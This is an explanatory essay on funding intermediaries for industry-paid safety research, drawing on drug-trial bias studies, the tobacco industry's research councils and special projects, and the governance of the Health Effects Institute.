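# Independent intermediaries for industry-funded safety research

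## What a funding intermediary is and the argument for using one

A funding intermediary takes money from companies and decides, in their place, which research to fund with it. The source of the money, here called the *payer*, may be one firm or a trade association. Usually the research concerns harm from the payer's own products, such as whether cigarettes cause cancer, whether exhaust fumes damage the lungs, whether radio waves from a mobile phone affect the brain, or whether an AI system would deceive the people who run it. The companies that sell the product have the most to lose from an unwelcome answer, but they are often also the ones with money to fund the research. The hope is that an intermediary lets researchers use that money without the companies interfering in their work.

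The mobile phone industry has tried funding intermediaries more than once since the 1990s, in different countries and under different rules, so its programmes allow comparisons that are hard to make in other industries.

### Why companies pay for research into harm

Much of the reason companies fund research on their own products is practical. The people who build a product know it best. They also hold the data and hear from customers, so a company is often well placed to notice a harm early, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Regulators and buyers know much less, and somebody has to pay for the tests. Carmakers run fuel-economy tests on new models and sunscreen makers hire laboratories, as Oostrom notes in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). In medicine, manufacturers usually pay. Oostrom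 puts the industry's share of trials at about 70 per cent and the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million. The share is higher for cancer, where companies sponsored a little over 80 per cent of the trials listed in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov between 2008 and 2024, according to Allen's *Industry and federally backed cancer trials diverge in goals, analysis finds* (2026).

Public money often cannot fill the gap. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put US federal grants for the study of misinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, which is about 0.6 per cent of what Meta spent in that one year. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of Meta's budget presumably goes on building products.

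Companies also fund research for strategic reasons. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 publications on corporate influence over science, covering eight industries from alcohol to tobacco. All eight industries funded what the paper calls "safe" research, which may be sound but whose subject guarantees that it will not hurt the company. The paper identifies the aims as weaker policy, fewer lawsuits and more sales. The threat of lawsuits can encourage or discourage research. A company that expects to be sued wants studies to cite in its defence, but lawyers advised British American Tobacco against doing research in countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil, where the results might help plaintiffs.

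Public pressure is a simpler motive. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy got hold of Facebook users' data, Facebook joined Social Science One, a programme for sharing data with academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote researchers in the field who saw this as an attempt to get good press and relief from political pressure. Research funded for such reasons can still have value, because a company can want to know the truth while also wanting to look responsible and to have evidence for its defence.

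*Funder influence* is any effect of the funder's interests on which questions researchers ask, who answers them, how, and what gets published. Some of it is harmless or even useful, as when an engineer at the company suggests a better way to measure exposure. *Capture* occurs when a body meant to serve the public regularly serves the industry it studies or oversees. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and was brought about by industry influence. By that definition, a company that tells a regulator something true and helpful has influenced the regulator without capturing it. The same distinction applies to bodies that fund research.

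*Perceived capture* is outsiders' belief that capture has happened, whether or not it has, and actual capture can go unnoticed. The *funding effect* is the measured tendency of industry-funded studies to report results that favor the funder. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, a Canadian study, describes the effect as well established across fields and independent of a study's methodological quality. Because the effect is a pattern across many studies, it cannot show that any single study is biased, and on its own it does not reveal how the pattern arose.

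### How much the payer's money changes results

The standard measurement comes from drug trials. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published it in 2017 as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, through Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies under other sponsors. Their search stopped in 2015, so the figures are now a historical baseline. The company-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on results as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. On harms, which are what safety research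 is about, they had four papers and an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which rules out very little.

The sponsored studies matched the independent ones on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and did better on blinding (keeping people in the trial unaware of who gets which treatment). Yet their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate for independent studies. A careful reader using the usual checklist would have missed whatever biased them. That is a reason to look at who controls a study, since inspecting the finished paper may not be enough.

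The baseline doesn't show whether the funding caused the difference, because companies may simply test better drugs. To address this, Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials of Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in her data, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without the maker's involvement.

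Most of that gap arose because trials favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors had manipulated visible features of trial design, such as dose, length or type of patient. However, her method holds the rival drug fixed, so it doesn't capture the effect of choosing a weaker rival, which she finds companies tend to do.

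A later synthesis, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a lower value means that commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval (0.85 to 1.06) that includes no difference. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that examined only who paid for the trial, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of 12 per cent, in those that examined whether the funder was likely to have influenced it.

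This number is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an intermediary, because if money does its damage through control, taking the control away ought to help. But it should not carry too much weight, because the two figures come from different sets of studies, nobody assigned influence at random, and Nejstgaard and colleagues themselves ask for confirmation. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Oostrom's. This may be partly because a rival manufacturer with the opposite interest paid for some of her comparison trials, but she finds an effect without those trials too. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on writing trial protocols, still describes it as "debatable" whether the money matters less than the influence.

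Company funding does not always push the numbers up, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller estimated effects in industry-sponsored animal experiments on statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), even though the industry-sponsored papers more often reached a favourable written conclusion (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). One guess is that companies need accurate animal results to choose which drugs to take into expensive human trials. If so, the bias depends on the funder's interest in a particular result, and funders sometimes have an interest in accuracy.

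### The decisions through which influence passes

According to Medical Xpress (2017), the Cochrane reviewers named several points at which a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. If we reorganize that list by decision and add funding, we get six decisions: the agenda, the choice of researchers, the study design, access to data, publication, and renewal of funding.

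A handset maker that offers to pay for research on phones and sleep can steer the work, before anyone collects data, towards teenagers' bedtime habits and away from anything the handset does. Studies of habits may be good science, but they cannot reveal a fault in the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this steering "industrial distraction". *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects with food-industry sponsors, in which 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise and 10 per cent at highly processed food. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives an older example. Between 1959 and 1971 the sugar industry paid for work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. It is less clear whether industry money has shifted the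 agenda of universities as a whole. Researchers disagree, according to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, and surveys are a weak way to find out, because scientists may not notice what has shaped their choice of topic.

When the handset maker picks a laboratory, it could look for scientists whose methods seldom detect effects on sleep, pay them well, and never contact them again. The published research would be biased even though nobody had lied or taken instructions. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection", and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite drugs for irregular heartbeat as an example. Companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and the money helped those researchers become prominent in the field. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies do something similar in AI policy,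 supporting people who sincerely hold convenient views rather than paying them to change their minds.

Designing a study involves dozens of small choices that can affect its results. A trial can test a drug against a placebo instead of its best competitor. Legg and colleagues describe how a mining company in Papua New Guinea understated the harm from its mine, partly by failing to measure certain variables. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers once accepted a lenient statistical threshold (p below 0.1) when they reported benefits to users' well-being. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the number of comparisons raised it to 0.076, which no longer counted as significant. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues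 object to using a stricter rule for harms than for benefits. Funders do take part in these choices. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on how to report trials, summarises a survey of 200 trials that companies had paid for in full. The funder was involved in the design of 87 per cent, the analysis of 73 per cent and the reporting of 87 per cent.

Who gets access to data is a separate decision, and perhaps the most important one for technology companies. The sleep researchers may need usage logs that only the handset maker has. Academics in Social Science One waited almost two years for Facebook's data, and had already written several papers when it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no evidence that the omission was intentional, but the academics had nothing to check the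 data against. Some drug trials have a milder form of this weakness, because only the sponsor can see the complete dataset.

The measured bias is clearest in publication, as Oostrom's trials show. A funder can withhold a result, delay it, or soften the wording. According to Legg and colleagues, gambling companies have had scientists sign contracts giving up their right to publish.

Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, argues that even the possibility of losing a company's support has a chilling effect on researchers. A handset maker, for example, need not threaten anybody, because a laboratory that hopes for a second grant will think about it while writing up the first. An intermediary is under the same pressure if its payer is free to stop paying, and this pressure is a *renewal threat*.

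### Telling an intermediary from its neighbours

A workable test of whether an organization counts as an intermediary is to check who makes each of the six decisions, regardless of the name on the letterhead.

| Arrangement | Who picks the questions and the researchers | Who controls design, data and publication | Who decides whether the money continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract research | Payer | Payer, through the contract | Payer |
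| Trade association's own programme | Association staff or committees | Association, or researchers on its terms | Member companies |
| Unrestricted gift to a university | University | University researchers | Payer |
| Front group | Payer, under another name | Payer, under another name | Payer |
| Funding intermediary | Experts independent of the payer | Researchers, under the intermediary's rules | Usually the payer |
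| Levy | Whoever the law appoints | Whoever the law appoints | Legislature |

Real bodies do not always fit these types neatly. An intermediary normally has a *firewall*, a set of written rules that keep the payer from choosing projects, seeing results early or altering publications. In contract research, the rules instead give the payer control. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, companies control most of the trials they initiate, often through agreements with the investigators, and limits on publication are sometimes in a separate contract that the trial protocol does not fully describe. A trade association's own programme puts some distance between any single firm and the researchers, but the people who choose the projects still answer to the industry.

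An unrestricted gift looks more like an intermediary, because the company gives up control of the agenda. But there is no separate body between the company and the researchers, and the university would probably like another gift. Many gifts are also tied to a subject. In November 2018, a month after Canada legalised cannabis, two Canadian universities announced research chairs with sponsorship from cannabis companies. The topics, which included the medicinal potential of cannabis compounds, were set before anyone was appointed.

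A front group is harder to distinguish from an intermediary because it looks like an independent body. Coca-Cola created the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which issued statements on nutrition to health professionals under the institute's name. Tobacco companies similarly used foundations with official-sounding names that, according to Tobacco in Australia, did not reveal who was paying.

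Some cases remain in dispute. The cigarette company Philip Morris International paid for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a separate organisation that made research grants. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* accuses the foundation of claiming to meet proposed standards for the use of tobacco money even though no outside body had overseen its founding. *Conflicted and confused?* reports that British universities that refuse tobacco money often had no rule on whether they could accept the foundation's grants, which totalled about $80 million a year. In *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, Cohen, Zeller and colleagues set out criteria for sorting such cases and applied them to funding models that include tobacco-industry money. One member of their group worked at the Health Effects Institute, an intermediary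 for research on air pollution.

A levy is a payment that the law requires an industry to make. The table includes levies only because people confuse them with intermediaries. A levy determines where the money comes from, but not who spends it. A government could give the proceeds to an independent board, which would then be an intermediary that companies could not threaten to stop funding. It could also give them to a ministry, or even back to the industry's own committee.

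### The argument in four premises

Several critics of industry funding end up recommending something like an intermediary. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* suggests that independent administration of industry payments may be the best available control on corporate influence. Kirkham sees nothing wrong with companies funding an area of research. He wants them to stop giving to named individuals and to give to organisations, with reviewers who have no tie to the company and do not know who the applicants are. The reasoning behind such proposals goes roughly like this:

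1. Funder influence passes through decisions that one can list.
2. An intermediary can take those decisions out of the payer's hands.
3. The people who then take them do not depend on the payer.
4. Outsiders can check that all of this is so.

Therefore the research is less biased, and outsiders trust it more, than if the payer had funded it directly.

The conclusion compares an intermediary only with direct funding by the payer, not with public funding, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues would prefer where governments can find the money, or with having no research at all. An intermediary could therefore do everything its supporters promise and still be worse than an ordinary public research council. The conclusion also includes two separate claims, that an intermediary lowers bias and that it raises trust. Lower bias depends on the payer really having lost control, while trust depends on what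 outsiders can see, so people may doubt fair research or believe slanted research.

Considerable evidence, most of it in the cases above, supports the premise that influence passes through a list of decisions. But much industry influence doesn't involve funding decisions at all. Of the nineteen strategies that Legg and colleagues catalogue, only six concern the conduct and publication of research. The other thirteen include attacking scientists, lobbying over standards of proof, and building up the industry's scientific credibility, which a respectable intermediary might itself help to do.

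Some decisions will stay with the payer even when there is an intermediary. The payer writes the founding agreement and may be the only holder of the data. In Meta's election study, the academic leads picked their own team, but Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

It is easiest to make an intermediary's decision-makers independent when it opens. After that, anyone who wants the intermediary to survive has a reason to keep the industry that funds it content. In a small field, most of the qualified experts may also have already worked with the industry or hope to.

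Outside checking relies heavily on disclosure, which is unreliable even in medicine, where the rules are strictest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review that found undisclosed money from for-profit organisations in 26 of 54 trials that reported only non-profit funding. Even complete disclosure covers only funded studies, so if an intermediary quietly declines to fund a question, outsiders may have nothing to inspect.

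## Scientific advisory boards that the payer could bypass: the tobacco research councils

The second premise, that an intermediary can take decisions away from the payer, failed most clearly in the American tobacco industry. From 1954 to 1998, cigarette companies paid for research through councils with boards of respected outside scientists. The boards chose many of the projects, but the companies could still fund others without them.

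### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, after early studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 448 American newspapers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994), they promised research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with a panel of disinterested experts to screen proposals for scientific merit. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and by 1993 it had given out more than $223 million in grants.

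Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* cites internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson as evidence that the companies' private reason for founding the committee was public relations, to persuade people that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised the industry on how to manufacture uncertainty, according to the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023).

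The council's Scientific Advisory Board reviewed ordinary grant applications, but not the "special projects". From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions themselves, and Bero puts special-project awards between 1972 and 1991 at $14.6 million or more. According to leaked letters, a lawyer at one of two firms that worked for the industry would propose a grant to a particular researcher and ask the top lawyers of the big cigarette companies to approve it. If they agreed, the researcher received money in the council's name without the advisory board's approval.

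In 1981, for example, the council turned down Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University for regular funding. The lawyers then gave him a special-project grant to study genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, had written in 1978 that the special projects were partly a way to find scientists and doctors who could serve as witnesses.

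In another memo that year, Pepples gave a reason for the companies to keep a board of scientists. A cigarette maker needed to know what science was finding, but a bad result from its own laboratory or a contractor could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". A bad result from an independent council was less dangerous, so the companies had a reason to leave the board some independence.

The council did have some independence. In 1977 Pepples learned that, without the companies' knowledge, it had paid for tests in which researchers injected mice with tobacco smoke condensate to see whether tumours would grow. Pepples was "somewhat jarred", the Los Angeles Times reported, and he worried about how such tests would look in court.

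That episode is a reason to read one finding narrowly. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero et al., 1995) concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. This fits the special projects and the work that law firms funded directly, but it fits the board's own grants less well. Those grants seem to have been most of the council's spending, since the $14.6 million known to have gone to special projects is under 7 per cent of the council's $223 million, though the true amount may be higher. Much of the paper's evidence also consisted of memos between lawyers, who presumably wrote most about the projects they ran.

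The special projects still mattered a great deal in court. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the cigarette companies in a racketeering case that also named the council as a defendant. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), discussed the special projects under the topic of joint research directed by executives and lawyers, separately from the council's other research. CNNMoney (2006) quoted her finding that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in creating and sustaining the scheme.

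### How sound studies can add up to a misleading picture

Suppose smoking causes most lung cancer, and genes, diet and stress make small differences. A council pays for forty careful studies of the minor factors and two of smoking, and every study reports a true result. Someone who reads all forty-two will find no errors, but may conclude that lung cancer has many causes and that smoking is only one candidate. A company's lawyer can tell a jury the same thing and cite forty good papers.

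The tobacco industry's law firms chose and paid for research on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Some special projects looked for reasons other than smoking why smokers had more heart disease and lung cancer. Such work has a proper place in science. If people under stress smoke more and also fall ill more, stress is a *confounder*, a third factor that can make smoking look more harmful than it is, and researchers should check for it. But a funder that pays mainly for such checks will produce a long list of possible confounders and very little evidence about how much of smokers' extra disease remains after accounting for them.

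A brief from the Academic Senate, which represents faculty at the University of California, San Francisco, says that the better industry-funded studies are mostly about substances other than tobacco, and that this work has become known as "distracting research". Cohen and colleagues likewise say that critics of the industry's research bodies objected to the narrow agendas, not to the integrity of individual grantees. Research funded by the gambling industry similarly tends to emphasise the psychology and genes of people who become addicted, according to Bero in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

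Ordinary peer review will not catch a skewed choice of research topics, because reviewers score proposals one at a time. They can reject a bad study of diet, but they are not asked to consider why the program has so many studies of diet.

### The Center for Indoor Air Research

By the late 1980s the dispute had spread to second-hand smoke. In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it causes disease. Two years later Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose stated mission was objective research on indoor air, including tobacco smoke. In 1992 the Center dropped tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and Bero reports that its agenda then moved away from the health effects of second-hand smoke.

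In *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), Barnes and Bero asked whether the industry's money had affected the content, quality or use of the Center's research. The Center awarded projects in two ways, which could be compared. The dollar amounts and shares below are from Bero's later account of the analysis.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|
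| Who chose them | Outside scientists | Tobacco company executives on the board of directors |
| Awards, 1989 to 1993 | $11.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Topic | 70 per cent on pollutants other than tobacco smoke | Almost two-thirds on second-hand smoke |
| Support for the industry's position | Less likely | More likely |
| Use by the industry against smoking restrictions | Less likely | More likely |

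The executives controlled about a quarter of the money, and probably a larger share of the money for research on tobacco smoke. If smoke projects cost about as much as the others in their class, that share was over 40 per cent.

Most of the special-reviewed projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its health effects. This suited the industry, which often argued that non-smokers inhaled too little smoke to be harmed. Six Center-funded researchers testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's view. Data from two special-reviewed projects went to hearings on workplace air, and data from a third to a hearing on a proposed smoking ban on aircraft.

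The comparison is useful because both classes of project had the same payer, institution and years, while different people chose them. Like the drug-trial figures from Nejstgaard and colleagues, it suggests that control matters as well as money. But the executives chose both the topics and the researchers, so the figures cannot show how much each choice contributed. The outside scientists' projects also look better partly because most of them were not about tobacco smoke. Nobody knows what those scientists would have found if they had controlled the whole budget and spent it on tobacco smoke.

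Some of the Center's exposure research was also unsound. One study concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee found that data in the study had been altered and fabricated, which the study's author disputed. In an earlier study by the same organisation, the industry's trade association chose where the researchers measured smoke. The 16 Cities Study, which the Center also funded, pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that R.J. Reynolds was heavily involved in designing the study and never clearly disclosed it, and that the same data, presented differently, support smoke-free workplaces.

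Other choices are harder to judge. A 1997 draft for a workshop on asthma and allergies argued for funding research on them, partly because asthma was increasing among inner-city residents and could be fatal. Any public funder might have given the same reasons. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* interprets the plan as a way to play down the role of smoke, because Philip Morris was already blaming children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers. That interpretation is plausible, but it depends on the company's other conduct, since asthma was itself a reasonable subject to study.

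Barnes and Bero cautiously suggested that the industry paid for the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and good publicity and to draw attention away from tobacco smoke. A 1993 draft company document, which the campaign group Essential Action later listed, supports the point about credibility. It attributes the Center's credibility to its independent investigators and its science advisory board, and notes that some scientists could take money from the Center but not from tobacco companies.

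### Criteria for judging a programme

In 1998 the companies' legal settlement with American states dissolved both bodies, but researchers went on arguing about whether any arrangement could make tobacco money acceptable. Thirty people met in Austin, Texas, in 2007, ranging from researchers who took the money to people who thought no tobacco control researcher should. Cohen and colleagues published the resulting criteria in 2009:

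1. The selection process is open and uses independent reviewers.
2. Applicants compete for the money.
3. Researchers own their data and may publish freely.
4. People independent of the industry set the research agenda.
5. An independent board governs the programme without needing the payer's approval.
6. Written, enforced rules deal with conflicts of interest among applicants and reviewers.
7. The industry gains as little as possible in public relations that harm public health.
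8. The arrangement is feasible.

They then applied the criteria to four models.

| Model | Integrity of the research process | Public relations gain for the industry | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax or licence fee | Potentially very high, unless legislators give the industry a seat | Almost none | Exists in California, hard to pass elsewhere |
| Payment ordered by a court or agreed in a settlement | Potentially very high, with a small risk of industry representation | None, or slight after a settlement | Hard in many countries |
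| Voluntary payment through an independent third party | Good if the third party really is independent | Some | Low to moderate |
| Voluntary payment straight to universities | Doubtful, since the industry can control the topics | Extremely high | Highest, and the most common |

The models that scored best on integrity were the hardest to set up. The scores are the group's judgements, not measurements, and the third-party model's score assumes the independence that such a body would have to demonstrate. Cohen and colleagues knew of no case in which tobacco companies had given research money to a truly independent third party. Earlier attempts had failed because the industry controlled the body or the firewalls were too weak.

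An assessor who looked only at the ordinary grants of the Council for Tobacco Research would have rated it fairly well on several of the criteria. Outside scientists reviewed those grants, and the industry said grantees were free to publish. The assessor would have caught the special projects only by applying the criteria to all of the council's money. Cohen and colleagues also wanted a prestigious outside group to review any such programme, perhaps every five years, and publish a report. A reviewer with access to the council's accounts could have asked who had approved each grant.

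### The grantees' defence

Many scientists who took tobacco money denied that it had corrupted them. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think his findings had been restricted and that there was no quid pro quo. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard, regularly received special-project money and argued that smoking did not cause heart disease. He said the council had supported all kinds of research, including work contrary to the companies' interests. The mouse tests support this claim.

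*When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry* recalls that Abbott Lawrence Lowell, president of Harvard from 1909 to 1933, used to say he would take money from anyone who did not tell him how to spend it. Many of the council's grantees could have passed this test. But it protects only the person who receives the money. It doesn't address why the funder chose that person, or how the funder will use the reputation that good research earns. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* raised the second problem in 1995, when it urged medical schools and researchers to refuse tobacco money to avoid giving the companies "an appearance of credibility", according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*.

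The defence can therefore be true of the grantees without justifying the councils. The publication of unwelcome findings is good evidence that the companies did not dictate every result, but weaker evidence about how the councils treated the researchers afterwards. Between 1990 and 1994, the Center funded Arthur Penn of New York University to study chickens exposed to tobacco smoke. Some of his experiments found more plaque in the birds' arteries, and the Center then refused to fund more of his work. Funders turn down renewals for many reasons, and one case cannot establish a policy, but other researchers in the field would probably have noticed the refusal.

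### When a board's control is real

The council's board could approve research that the companies' lawyers disliked, as it did with the mice, but it could not stop the lawyers from funding Rothschild after the council turned him down. An expert board has real control only if its refusals are final, so no money can leave the intermediary by another route. The experts also need to choose the research questions, because a board that only screens applications for quality can approve a hundred good studies of indoor air without ever asking for one on whether second-hand smoke causes heart disease.

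Who gives final approval also matters. In 2000 Philip Morris started an External Research Program with a structure much like the Center's. It had outside peer reviewers and a six-member science advisory board, three of whose members had earlier ties to the Center. It also had an internal committee of anonymous members that reviewed and approved grants.

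## Shared funding and separate committees: the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston that funds research on air pollution, bars its funders' employees from sitting on the board that gives final approval to grants. Unlike the tobacco councils, the Institute also has a second funder whose interests often conflict with the industry's. Vehicle and engine makers have provided about half of its core money, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust from their products, has provided the other half.

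In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and Daniel Greenbaum, president of the Health Effects Institute for many years, describes the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science" that did little to improve understanding (*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, 2022). The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives looked for a better approach in 1978 and 1979, and the Institute opened in 1980. Its founding chair, Archibald Cox, proposed it as a model for cooperation between government and the people it regulates.

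### Who takes each decision

The table lists who makes each of the six decisions through which a payer can influence research. It is based on Greenbaum's account and the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), so it describes the rules as the Institute presents them.

| Decision | Who takes it | What the payers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Research Committee, guided by a five-year plan | Suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals |
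| Choice of researchers | Research Committee, with the board's approval | Nothing |
| Study design | Researchers, overseen by the Research Committee | Influence the call that the design must answer |
| Access to data | Researchers, but the Institute can demand all the data | Use whatever the researchers release |
| Publication | Review Committee, with the board's approval of the process | Nothing |
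| Renewal | The payers, every five years | Stop paying |

The board protects the rest of the institute from the funders' influence. The EPA's administrator and the main industry funders must both agree to each board member, so either side can block a candidate it considers partisan. The funders have no further say in appointments, because the board appoints the two scientific committees without consulting them.

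The Research Committee writes each call for proposals. Outside experts score the applications, and the committee then judges the best ones on merit and on what they would add to a coherent programme. The tobacco councils' reviewers had no such task. Once a study is under way, the committee reads progress reports, and outside auditors check studies that involve human subjects or are likely to affect regulation.

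A separate Review Committee, which has no part in selection or oversight, evaluates the final report, because people who have chosen a study and overseen it for three years may not be its best judges. Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that at least two biostatisticians take part in each review and that the Institute's contracts let it obtain the underlying data. The committee then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, and the Institute prints it with the report. The review gives some protection against slanted analysis and conclusions that go beyond the results.

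Researchers may publish in journals whenever they like, but they must also give the Institute a full report of every analysis, including those that found no effect. The rule addresses the publication bias that Oostrom found in drug trials.

The Institute takes no policy positions. According to Greenbaum, the board feared that if it did, people would read its later results as support for positions it had already taken. The rule probably also makes funding renewals a little more secure, since a company that loses a fight over a standard cannot complain that it paid for the other side's lobbying.

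The conflict-of-interest rules bar committee members who work for a payer or have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, but they allow members who have received funding from industry or the EPA in the past. Greenbaum argued that a stricter rule would exclude some of the best experts. That is probably true in a small field, but the current rule relies on the board's judgement of individuals.

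### Why two payers can be safer than one

Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, used the Institute as a case of a *boundary organisation*, a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. They argued that being accountable to opposing outside authorities makes such a body more stable than isolation would. The same reasoning applies to a body that answers to both a regulator and the companies it regulates.

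Suppose a study finds that diesel exhaust damages the lungs. Engine makers would prefer a report that plays down the finding, while an EPA that is drafting a stricter rule would prefer one that states it strongly. If the Institute softens the wording to please the engine makers, it risks losing the support of the EPA, whose own scientists could spot the change. The safest course for the staff is to publish what the study found. A body that had only the engine makers to please would not face this opposing pressure. British research on mobile phones later used the same equal split of funding between government and industry.

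The protection covers only the questions on which the funders disagree, and they sometimes agree. A car company saves money each year a new standard is delayed. A regulator that faces lawsuits or a hostile Congress may also welcome three more years of study. If both want delay, neither will object to a slow programme, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no funding to withdraw in protest.

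An equal split also gives each payer more power than its half of the budget suggests, because if one leaves, the Institute loses half its core funding and depends on a single payer, which its founders wanted to avoid. A reputation for neutrality does not guarantee survival either. Guston and colleagues compare boundary organisations with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and was respected as politically neutral. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

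### What federal auditors found

Congress had its auditors, the GAO, examine the Institute after six years. The GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) covered the Institute's structure and internal controls, the quality and relevance of its research, its success in reducing technical disputes between the EPA and industry, and its value for money. The Institute then had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed four. The auditors judged the research to be of high quality and found no reason to stop the funding.

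Officials from the EPA and the industry told the auditors that the work was credible and objective. Their agreement matters because the two sides had got on badly in the 1970s. But both funded the institute, and because it had finished only four projects, they had seen few results that might have annoyed them.

The verdict on usefulness was more mixed. The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors suggested more open dialogue between the EPA and the Institute to increase the number of projects that both considered relevant. This advice is reasonable, but an intermediary that studies only what its funders find relevant gives them some control over its agenda. Some of the research that the EPA did not rate as highly relevant may therefore have been a sign of independence.

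In 2005, the EPA Office of Inspector General questioned $2.0 million of the $12.0 million that the Institute had charged to an EPA grant, because staff time sheets did not separate work for the EPA from work for industry (*Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01*). The Institute replied that there was nothing to separate, since both payers funded one joint programme and each bore half the cost. The auditors rejected this, pointing out that the Institute's own accounts had separate categories for the two payers. They did not assess the quality of the research, and they questioned none of the $10 million in research contracts. Pooling the money keeps any study from belonging to one payer but, as this dispute shows, it also makes it harder for outsiders to trace who paid for what.

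### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

The Institute's best-known project tested two studies that it had not commissioned. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study, published in 1995, covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities. In the 50 cities where researchers had measured fine particles, the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

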